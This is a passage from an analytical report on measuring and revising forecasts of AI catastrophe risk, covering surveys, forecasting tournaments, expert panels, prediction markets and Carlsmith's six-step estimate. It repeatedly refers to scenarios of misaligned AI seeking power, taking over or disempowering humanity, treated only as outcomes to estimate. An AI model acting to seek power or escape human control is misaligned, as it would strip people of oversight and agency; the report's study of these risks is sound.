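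An underlying share can't be below zero, so anyone who reported 5% or less for at least one scenario, as 77% of respondents did, must have a w (the weight pulling answers toward an equal split) of 0.3 or less. If w were 0.3 for everyone, the reported mean of 25% for "other" would correspond to an underlying mean of 28.6%. The pull would have lowered the answer for "other", so it can't explain why "other" came out ahead of the five named scenarios.

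The fault-tree results support the same conclusion, since they suggest that people neglect what a list omits. But respondents also had reasons to choose "other" that were unrelated to unknown dangers, because the definition of catastrophe was broad and the scenarios overlapped. The survey's 25% may therefore understate the probability of everything outside the five descriptions and still overstate the probability respondents gave to dangers they could not identify.

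The organisers could have measured the effect of the list by giving a random half of respondents a shorter one, with the three scenarios about misaligned AI merged into one. An equal split across the four remaining options would have given misaligned AI 25% instead of 50%. If w were 0.3 and the underlying share were 50%, respondents who saw the shorter list would have reported 42.5%. The finding that misaligned AI accounts for half of the risk may therefore depend somewhat on how the organisers divided the scenarios, but an effect of this size would not overturn it.

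### Ord's allowance for unforeseen risks

In *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. For risks from human activity, he gave separate estimates of 1 in 30 for "unforeseen" risks and 1 in 50 for "other" risks. Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists the dangers in the "other" category, including nanotechnology, permanent dystopias and microbes brought back from other planets. Ord could name these dangers, so only the 1 in 30 represents risks he knew he might be missing.

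Ord's 1 in 30 is a fifth of his total of 1 in 6, which happens to match the survey's median of 20% for "other". But his figure covers unforeseen dangers from every technology, while the survey's covers only AI and includes scenarios that respondents could describe.

Ord said in an interview (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*) that he didn't give a lower estimate because people 50 or 100 years ago would have had great difficulty predicting today's greatest risks. His book uses the example of scientists in 1930, who would have missed nuclear weapons because nobody discovered fission until 1938. They would also have missed engineered pandemics and AI.

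Ord found it harder to say why the number shouldn't be higher. An interviewer suggested that a hundred years is a short time for unknown dangers to appear, and Ord agreed this could be right. He added that there was a decent chance humanity would begin to manage such risks better within the century.

These reasons support a substantial allowance, but not any particular number. Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 1% to 10% for unforeseen risks. In 2015, Pamlin and Armstrong had put "unknown consequences" at 0.1%, about a thirtieth of Ord's estimate. Michael Dickens (2020), in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, found almost no other attempts to estimate this risk.

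Dickens argues that unknown risks could be larger still, because the most recently discovered risks tend to look the most dangerous. He also considers a less worrying explanation, that a new risk may look large only because nobody has yet collected the evidence that would lower the estimate, as astronomers have done for asteroids. He does not find this convincing for existential risks in general. If it holds for threat models, though, people may give a new one too much probability at first and reduce it later. A survey taken soon after the threat model was named would then overstate the lasting change.

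Identifying a new threat model for AI might not reduce Ord's 1 in 30. Commenting on Dickens's essay, Stefan Schubert suggested that few risks may fall outside Ord's broad categories, although people could still discover new ways for AI to cause a catastrophe within them. Similarly, people feared from 1945 that nuclear weapons could end humanity, but scientists didn't describe nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, until the early 1980s. Ord thinks the earlier fear was reasonable even without that mechanism. Someone who already had that fear could have learned of nuclear winter without changing their estimate of the total risk, because they had already counted the danger it explained.

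The same could be true of gradual disempowerment. Five years before the paper that named it, *The Precipice* mentioned "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future" in which people hand an ever larger share of power to AI systems. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that the book doesn't make clear whether the 1 in 10 estimate for unaligned AI includes this. Ord's table has no other entry for AI, so he may have counted the slow slide in that estimate, thought its probability was negligible, or left it out.

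### Measuring recognized unawareness

After respondents have divided the risk, researchers could ask them to split their answer for "other" into scenarios they could describe in a sentence, combinations of listed scenarios, and dangers they could not describe. A person with 25% in "other" might assign 10, 5 and 10 percentage points to these, and only the 10 points for dangers they could not describe would count as recognized unawareness.

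The order of the questions would matter. The fault-tree results suggest that respondents who first write down every unlisted scenario they can think of would then neglect whatever they left out. Respondents who first estimate the probability of unknown scenarios avoid this, but may not notice how much of that probability belongs to scenarios they could have described. Randomly assigning half the respondents to each order would show how much the order affects their estimates.

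Researchers can check forecasts of how much of the "other" share will later be named, even though nobody can check a probability for unknown dangers against actual AI catastrophes. In 2020, they could have asked respondents how much of their "other" share they expected the field to have named by 2025. In 2025, they could have shown the same people the new threat models and asked how much of the old share each one accounted for. Respondents who had expected 3 points to be named, but then assigned 12 to the new threat models, would have learned that they had underestimated how much the field didn't know in 2020.

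This check would still be imperfect because researchers can influence how many threat models they name. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett recommended more work on devising new scenarios. A sudden increase in new threat models might therefore mean that more people are looking for them rather than that more unknown dangers exist.

### A repeat survey that lists gradual disempowerment

Suppose researchers repeated the 2020 survey with gradual disempowerment as a sixth named scenario, and respondents gave it a mean share of 10%. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the five original scenarios start at 15% each, "other" at 25%, and the total risk at 10%.

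| | 2020 | Taken from "other" | Proportional rescaling | Fault-tree pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five original scenarios | 15% | 15% | 13.5% | 13.4% |
| "Other scenarios" | 25% | 15% | 22.5% | 23% |
| Gradual disempowerment | not listed | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Total risk of AI catastrophe** | **10%** | **10%** | **11%** | **could rise** |

If the probability given to gradual disempowerment was taken entirely from "other", the "other" share should fall by 10 points, and the five original scenarios and the total should not change. Under proportional rescaling, people add the new scenario as Ana did, so every old share shrinks by a tenth and the total rises to 11%.

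The last column assumes that people neglect unlisted dangers as much as the students did in the car experiment, where about a fifth of the missing causes' probability went to "all other problems". At that rate, only 2 of the 10 points for gradual disempowerment would come from "other", and the other 8 would come from the five original scenarios. The shares would then look almost the same as under proportional rescaling, even though respondents might have known about gradual disempowerment all along and changed only their answers. A higher total wouldn't show that they had learned of a new danger, because a longer list can also raise the total.

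The researchers could give half of the new respondents the original list and half the longer one. The difference between the two groups' answers would show the effect of listing the scenario. To see whether beliefs had changed, the researchers could compare the answers to the original list with those from 2020, allowing for changes in who belongs to the field.

A sample of 75 people would be enough to detect the 10-point fall in "other" but not the smaller falls. If answers vary as much as the most widely spread ones did in 2020, chance alone could produce a difference of about 7 points between two surveys of that size. If one sample were divided in half, each half would need about 75 people to detect a fall of the same size.

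Even a clear result could be hard to interpret, because gradual disempowerment and Part 1 of "What failure looks like" both describe humans losing influence without a sudden takeover. Respondents who counted gradual disempowerment under Part 1 in 2020 would now take its probability from Part 1, so "other" would not fall. AI-enabled coups would be an even poorer test of "other", since the 2020 description of misuse already covers most of them.

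It is unclear whether anyone has run such a repeat. *Solving the Right Problem*, a related project by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, aims to get researchers to agree on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Its first stage is a systematic review of published threat models. The project has asked researchers to suggest documents missing from the review, but not to estimate probabilities.

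## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and prediction platforms

People who answer a survey usually spend little time on each estimate and gain nothing from getting it right. Forecasting projects try to do better by rewarding careful forecasts or by collecting estimates often enough to detect changes soon after they happen. The main projects put the risk of AI catastrophe this century anywhere from below 1% to above 10%, depending on the forecasters and the definition of catastrophe. In the largest tournament, few people changed their minds after months of argument. None of the projects has yet tied a change in estimates to a new threat model.

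### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts in AI or another field related to existential risk. The others were superforecasters, people who had predicted events a year or two away with unusual accuracy in earlier contests. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the organisers, said in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that people often quoted the philosopher Ord's estimates in *The Precipice*, and he wanted to know whether experts in each field would agree with them.

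The team spent about six months writing definitions. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. Neither definition covers a future in which AI permanently disempowers humanity but leaves most people alive.

Participants went through four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters formed teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Everyone could then revise.
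3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and asked for forecasts again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

Participants also wrote explanations at every stage. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because it takes so long to learn who was right. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. Suppose a participant thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction but expects the median superforecaster to say 0.5%. She enters both numbers, but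 only the second affects her score, so the organisers still relied on her to report her own estimate honestly. They also paid cash prizes to people whose explanations their teammates found most useful.

### What the two groups estimated

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these final medians. About 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters answered.

| AI causes... | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
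|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Some participants doubted that an AI system could kill everyone, because millions of people live in remote places and finding them would take a lot of resources. Others listed ways it could happen, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains.

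The forecasts also give a rough idea of how much probability the superforecasters left for causes nobody had listed. Their median for extinction from any cause, which they estimated separately, was 1%. Their medians for AI, nuclear war, disease and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%, which leaves more than half of the total for other causes. For catastrophe, the four causes account for about 8 of the 9 percentage points. The gap for extinction is weak evidence that the superforecasters left much probability for unlisted causes, because medians need not add up and many people may have rounded their total to 1%. Any such probability would also cover every technology, so unknown AI dangers would be only one part of it.

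The experts were not a representative sample of AI researchers. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 42% of all the tournament's experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger. The briefing material may also have influenced the answers, since it quoted seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%.

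Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth at this task, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24% for experts and 0.088% for superforecasters. Nobody has established that people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events decades away, so this result is weak grounds for trusting the lower numbers. The expert figure also comes from only five people. The superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting one another, which could just mean that they belong to a small community and know what its members think.

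The very low numbers also call for some caution. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a follow-up to the experiment in which examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, greatly lowered the public's estimates. When the researchers removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. At the time of the interview, nobody had tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters.

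### What four months of argument changed

The median expert estimate of AI extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% in the last, and the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the two medians roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, while the ratio between them fell by about a third, from 12 to about 8. The gap narrowed only because the experts lowered their estimates, since the superforecasters' small drop moved them slightly further from the experts' position.

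Even the experts' fall is hard to interpret. Karger said it could reflect persuasion or news about AI safety during those months, and warned that the usual significance test treats the forecasts as independent, although the participants had been talking to each other. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the 6% includes people who later left, and they were more worried than those who stayed, their departure accounts for part of the fall.

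*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the main academic account of the tournament, concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views. Karger and colleagues consider this puzzling if participants were Bayesians who methodically weighed the evidence. It is less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when nobody will soon learn who was right.

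The format may also have made persuasion difficult. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and he noticed nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten the details. But closer discussion may not have helped much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project in 2023 whose two sides also still disagreed widely at the end.

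The superforecasters are the more interesting group for studying the effect of new threat models. Astral Codex Ten suggests that many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI extinction before. Over four months they could read about many ways it might happen, yet the superforecasters' median went down. Describing routes to disaster therefore does not always raise people's estimates of the total risk. The published results do not show which routes were new to whom, so it's impossible to say how much participants' awareness grew. Participants also read objections alongside the routes, and the effects of the two may have cancelled out. The second paper on goal misgeneralization appeared in the tournament's last month, too late to affect much of the discussion.

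The changes may also have been small because participants based their estimates partly on a general judgement about how fragile the world is. The evidence for this is that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological risks. Someone who reasons this way may leave their total unchanged when they learn of a new threat model, as with the new picture in Mahtani's coin story.

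### Did the more accurate forecasters see more risk?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI systems achieved.

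| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. It found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had come closer but had also underestimated it.

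The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters about climate technology, so these results are limited grounds for trusting the experts about extinction. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. The experts seem to have expected faster technological change in general, which was right for AI and wrong for these technologies.

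Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. The Institute also found almost no correlation between a person's short-term accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risk of catastrophe.

The errors about AI progress are a reason to revise the superforecasters' views on timing, but they don't directly show that 0.38% was too low. A person can expect very capable AI soon and still think it is unlikely to kill everyone. Most participants already expected human-level AI by 2100, so learning that it will arrive earlier would change their forecast only if they think an early arrival is more dangerous. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence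 exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### The panel that began in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to question the same people for three years. This makes LEAP better suited to tracking how people respond to threat models that appear years apart, which a four-month tournament can't show. The panel started with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry.

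The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included a question on AI catastrophe with the same threshold for a catastrophe as the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for separate estimates under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

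| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These numbers are a baseline for measuring changes of mind once the same people answer the same question again, ideally after someone has named a new threat model. The two scenarios will then help separate views about how fast AI will progress from views about how dangerous it is. Suppose a panelist thinks only these two scenarios are possible and gives the rapid one a probability of 25%. If she agrees with the medians above, her estimate of total risk by 2100 is 4%. If a year of fast progress raises that 25% to 75%, her estimate becomes 8%, although she considers AI no more dangerous than before at either speed. Her answer to a question without scenarios would show only that her estimate had doubled.

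The panel's other results don't directly give the missing probabilities for the scenarios. The Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but corrected its wording after a reader pointed out that the question was different. Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario came closest to reality. A panelist who is almost certain that the share will be 23% gives the same answer as one who only thinks 23% is the most likely share.

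The catastrophe question also poorly captures the two threat models named in 2025, gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled coups. It requires mass death directly caused by AI, and either could happen with few deaths. A question in the same wave about authoritarian government is more relevant to AI-enabled coups. The median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. This question is broader than the threat model because democracies can become authoritarian without a coup.

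### How much panelists revise

LEAP has so far published only one set of repeated answers that shows how individual panelists revised their views. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

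The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

About a quarter of participants changed their answer by more than a level, but the average changed by less than half a level because many of them moved in opposite directions. Naming a threat model could have the same effect if some readers find the model alarming and others think it shows that the case for AI risk is weak.

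Some of this movement may be noise. Few people can remember a probability distribution they wrote nine months earlier, and someone with unchanged beliefs might spread the numbers differently the second time. The Institute could measure this variation by repeating a question after a few weeks in which little has happened. To tell whether estimates of risk have changed, it would also need the repeated answers on catastrophe itself, since a person can expect AI to matter more without expecting it to do more harm.

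### Comparing 2022 with 2026

The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, without assuming any particular pace of AI progress. Four years later, LEAP's experts gave 10% if progress was rapid and 2% if it was slow. The definitions of catastrophe are similar enough to compare, but the participants differ too much for the lower numbers to show that experts have become less worried.

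The 2022 median came from about 30 AI experts recruited for a tournament on existential risk. LEAP has more than ten times as many experts, including economists and others who don't specialise in catastrophes. They answer a monthly questionnaire, without the months of team discussion that the tournament involved. If LEAP's experts had taken part in the 2022 tournament, their median might well have been below 12%. Superforecasters would allow a better comparison, because the Institute chose them for their earlier accuracy in both projects, but the Institute's written summary of LEAP's ninth wave gives AI catastrophe medians only for experts.

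The conditions also make it hard to compare these estimates with earlier ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites the ninth wave for estimates with no scenario attached: 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Both lie between the slow and rapid figures, as they should. The most comparable figures from the 2022 experts are 0.35% and 5%. The estimate for 2030 looks stable, but the time left until then had shrunk from about eight years to four and a half. If the risk were the same every year, the 2022 estimate of 0.35% would have fallen to about 0.2% by 2026. An unchanged estimate for a fixed date can therefore mean that people now see a higher risk per year.

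The tournament's exit survey asked participants to estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, but the question did not name AI as the cause. Superforecasters said 1%, compared with 0.225% from the same people for AI-caused extinction without the condition. Hadshar describes this as more than a fourfold increase. However, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause, without the condition, was also 1%. For experts, the conditional estimate and the unconditional estimate for any cause were both 6%. The increase could therefore come entirely from adding other causes of extinction, although some people probably assumed that the conditional question was only about AI.

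### A Delphi study with a lower threshold

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland obtained much higher estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. For 18 of them, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10%, assuming companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risk.

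LEAP's experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by the same year at 1% or less, even with rapid progress. Most of the difference probably comes from how "catastrophe" is defined. LEAP's definition requires about 800 million deaths. The Delphi study's threshold is a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy. Someone could think such a collapse is quite likely while considering mass death almost impossible.

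Answers to another question in LEAP's ninth wave support this explanation. It concerned an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15% by 2031, which is much closer to the Delphi figures. The threshold for deaths is far lower than a million, but the financial threshold is the same.

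The published averages for the 18 risks are not enough to calculate the experts' combined chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. If each risk had an independent 10% chance, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 18 always occurred together, it would be only 10%. The experts' total would lie somewhere between these extremes, because the risks overlap heavily. For example, one AI-assisted cyberattack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and security failures at once.

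The form of the question could also have raised the answers. For each risk, experts divided probability among five levels of severity, the highest being "catastrophic", so an equal division would give each level 20%. In the 2020 scenario survey, most respondents' answers were pulled towards equal shares with a weight of at most 0.3. If the same happened here with a weight of 0.3, an expert whose own estimate was 6% would report about 10%. Experts familiar with a risk may be less susceptible, but a result just above 10% should be treated with caution.

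The study's list includes dangers close to both of the threat models named in 2025. Experts placed the concentration of power among the five most severe risks, and another item covers the loss of human agency as people delegate decisions to AI. These judgements date from after both papers had appeared, so there is no earlier estimate to compare them with. Delphi rounds do show the same experts revising their judgements, but in response to their colleagues' opinions rather than to a new danger.

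### What the Metaculus record can show

Prediction platforms collect forecasts continuously, so in principle they are the best place to look for changes in the weeks after a new threat model is named. Metaculus, the best known, lets members of the public make and revise forecasts at any time and combines them into one number. It has long-running questions on human extinction by 2100 and on a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity.

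Published accounts contain only occasional values from these questions:

| When | What Metaculus forecasters estimated, by 2100 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | AI catastrophe | 6% |
| July 2023 | AI catastrophe | 15% |
| March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from any cause | 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |

The first two values come from Astral Codex Ten and the last from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which its authors have since updated. The values are too far apart in time to show whether forecasts moved in the weeks after the goal misgeneralization paper of October 2022, or after either of the 2025 papers. Showing that would require the platform's day-by-day history, which none of these accounts includes.

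The rise from 6% to 15% is still the largest recorded increase for any group in these years. One threat model paper appeared in that period, but so did ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letters on AI safety, which all reached far more people. In May 2023 the tournament's organisers asked a few of their forecasters whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and most did not, although they had seen the same news as the Metaculus forecasters. Metaculus may attract people who respond more strongly to AI news, or some of its increase may have come from newcomers.

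Even the level of the Metaculus estimate is uncertain. Hadshar lists it as 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, and 1.9% for extinction, in a comparison published with the tournament's results. The large gap between 4% and 15% may arise because Metaculus has several overlapping questions, some of which apply only if some kind of catastrophe happens. People who combine these questions in different ways or on different dates can get different answers, so a time series has to follow a single question throughout.

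### Who is forecasting, and how the platform combines them

Membership changes faster on an open platform than in any surveyed profession. Anyone can join after a headline, make one forecast and never return. The platform's aggregate forecast can then rise because worried people joined, just as the average estimate in a growing field can rise because of who enters it.

The way a platform combines forecasts can change its published figure even when no forecaster has changed their mind. If seven forecasters say 1% and three say 20%, the median is 1% and the mean is 6.7%, so a platform that switched from the median to the mean would appear to report a sharp rise in concern. Metaculus's public figure has generally been a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, whereas *The Economics of p(doom)* describes the 5% for 2026 as a mean. A median weighted this way also depends on who keeps updating.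 If the seven forecasters at 1% stop participating while the other three resubmit 20% after every new paper, the weight of the three grows until the median jumps from 1% to 20%.

To properly study how forecasts changed after a threat model was named, a researcher would need individual forecasts with their dates. She could then include only people who forecast both shortly before and shortly after the publication that named it. This group would probably be small, and people who revise within weeks are unlikely to be typical, but a change in the group's median would reflect changes of opinion.

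### The missing reward for predicting extinction

All the platforms share a problem with questions about extinction, because nobody will be there to collect if they were right. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from what happened. Let q be the probability a person really believes and p the one she enters. Her expected penalty is normally

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p equals q, so honesty is her best policy. But if the event is human extinction, nobody will ever apply the first part of the penalty. What remains is (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p is zero. A forecaster who cares only about her score should enter 0% even if she believes the risk is 50%.

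The same reasoning applies to a market. A contract that pays $1 after human extinction is worthless to its owner, so its price should be close to zero whatever traders believe. Distant dates cause the opposite error by discouraging traders from correcting a price that is too high. Suppose a contract on extinction by 2100 trades at 5 cents and a trader thinks the true risk is nearly zero. She can pay 95 cents for a contract that returns $1 if humanity survives. After 74 years she would have gained about 5%, far less than she could earn in a savings account, so she doesn't correct the price.

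Accurate forecasts are easier to reward when the catastrophe leaves survivors, and many Metaculus forecasters presumably answer honestly because they care more about the subject than their score. Still, small changes in an extinction forecast aren't reliable evidence that forecasters' beliefs have changed.

One way around the problem is to bet on researchers' opinions, since traders can then collect without a catastrophe. Manifold's play-money market *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* depends on whether the median in the next ESPAI survey exceeds 5%. The market probability was 69% in one snapshot. However, researchers' answers cluster so strongly on 5% that the median may stay there even if many of them become more worried.

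Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has published weekly estimates of catastrophic risks that depend much less on rewards. They come from a group of leading AI models, which search for information and explain their answers. Weekly estimates could show a change soon after a new threat model appears. Researchers could even give a paper describing the threat model to one copy of an AI model and withhold it from another, which they can't do reliably with experts who all read the same news. People might respond to the paper differently from AI models, though. The series also has its own composition effect, because the estimates can change whenever the Institute replaces an old AI model with a new one.

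## Public estimates by named individuals

Some people who work on AI risk have published estimates under their own names and later revised them, sometimes explaining why, which surveys rarely record. In the cases below, nobody cites a newly named threat model as the reason. However, there are only a few such cases, and the structure of the best-documented estimate leaves out most new routes to catastrophe.

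### A chain of six steps

That estimate is by Joe Carlsmith, who was then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided one route to catastrophe into six steps. He estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

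In 2023 a group of superforecasters estimated the same steps, and Carlsmith (2023) reported their medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build very capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
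| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

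After the first three steps, the superforecasters were twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith. But they ended up far more optimistic because they thought people would contain the damage, and many doubted that losing power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards the last step as largely a matter of ethics, and he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it.

When the superforecasters estimated the whole chain directly, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. The two figures need not match, but the gap is a reason not to treat the product as the group's opinion.

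In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his own estimate had risen from about 5% to more than 10%. He gave no reason in the note and no new figures for the steps. Small changes to their probabilities would have been enough. For example, adding ten percentage points each to steps 1, 3 and 5 and five each to steps 2 and 4 would have raised the product to 10.6%.

Critics think a chain like this biases the answer downwards. Someone who never gives any single step a probability above 80% can't put catastrophe above 26% if it requires six steps. If they instead list six things that must all go right for humanity to be safe, the same cap means they must put catastrophe at 74% or more. The AI researcher Nate Soares argued that the second kind of list may suit AI risk better. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland says he thinks Carlsmith should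 have asked how likely humanity is to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how likely it is to avoid one catastrophe.

Carlsmith tried to check for this bias by shortening the chain to three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%. He did not think this proved much, since he was already used to the six-step version.

### Routes outside the chain

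The total risk of AI catastrophe has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(all six steps) + P(catastrophe without all six steps)

Carlsmith's product covers only the first part, so he calls it a lower bound. He would have added a percentage point or two for other catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. He left out routes to catastrophe that don't centre on misaligned systems seeking power, such as AI that gives too much power to the wrong people.

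Suppose a reader accepts his 5.1%, then reads *AI-Enabled Coups* and decides there is an 8% chance that a catastrophic coup happens by 2070 without all six steps happening. Her total should be 13.1%, but the product of the six steps' probabilities stays at 5.1% however likely she thinks a coup is, because none of the steps is about a coup.

An argument about one of the steps does change the product. If she raised step 3 from 40% to 60% after reading the paper on learned optimization, the product would rise to 7.7%. A study that tracked only revisions of Carlsmith's product could therefore detect the effect of a new explanation of how AI systems come to seek power, but it would miss most new routes to catastrophe, even those that alarmed many readers.

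### Five people with more than one estimate

Besides Carlsmith, people who have published estimates at different times include the safety researchers Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander, and a forum writer whose second article on the subject is *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*.

| Person | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
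| Carlsmith | April 2021: about 5%, catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | May 2022: above 10%, same outcome | None |
| Carlsmith | May 2022: as above | November 2025: "double-digit", AI destroys humanity's entire future, no deadline | More pessimistic after studying a plan for safe AI in detail |
| Shah | 2020: about 5%, catastrophe from misaligned AI | 2020: about 9%, same outcome | More pessimistic about sudden jumps in AI ability |
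| Christiano | 2019: misaligned AI reduces the future's expected value by about 10% | 2023: 22% for AI takeover | None; different outcome |
| Alexander | March 2023: about 33% | 2026: 20% | None |
| Forum writer | First article: 3.38% | A year later: 17.42% | New probabilities for some of the same 11 claims |

Carlsmith's third estimate, in his post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, is "double-digit". That could mean anything from 10% to 99%, so it's unclear how much his pessimism grew. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could find for making very advanced AI safe, and concluded that it depended on either getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem for us.

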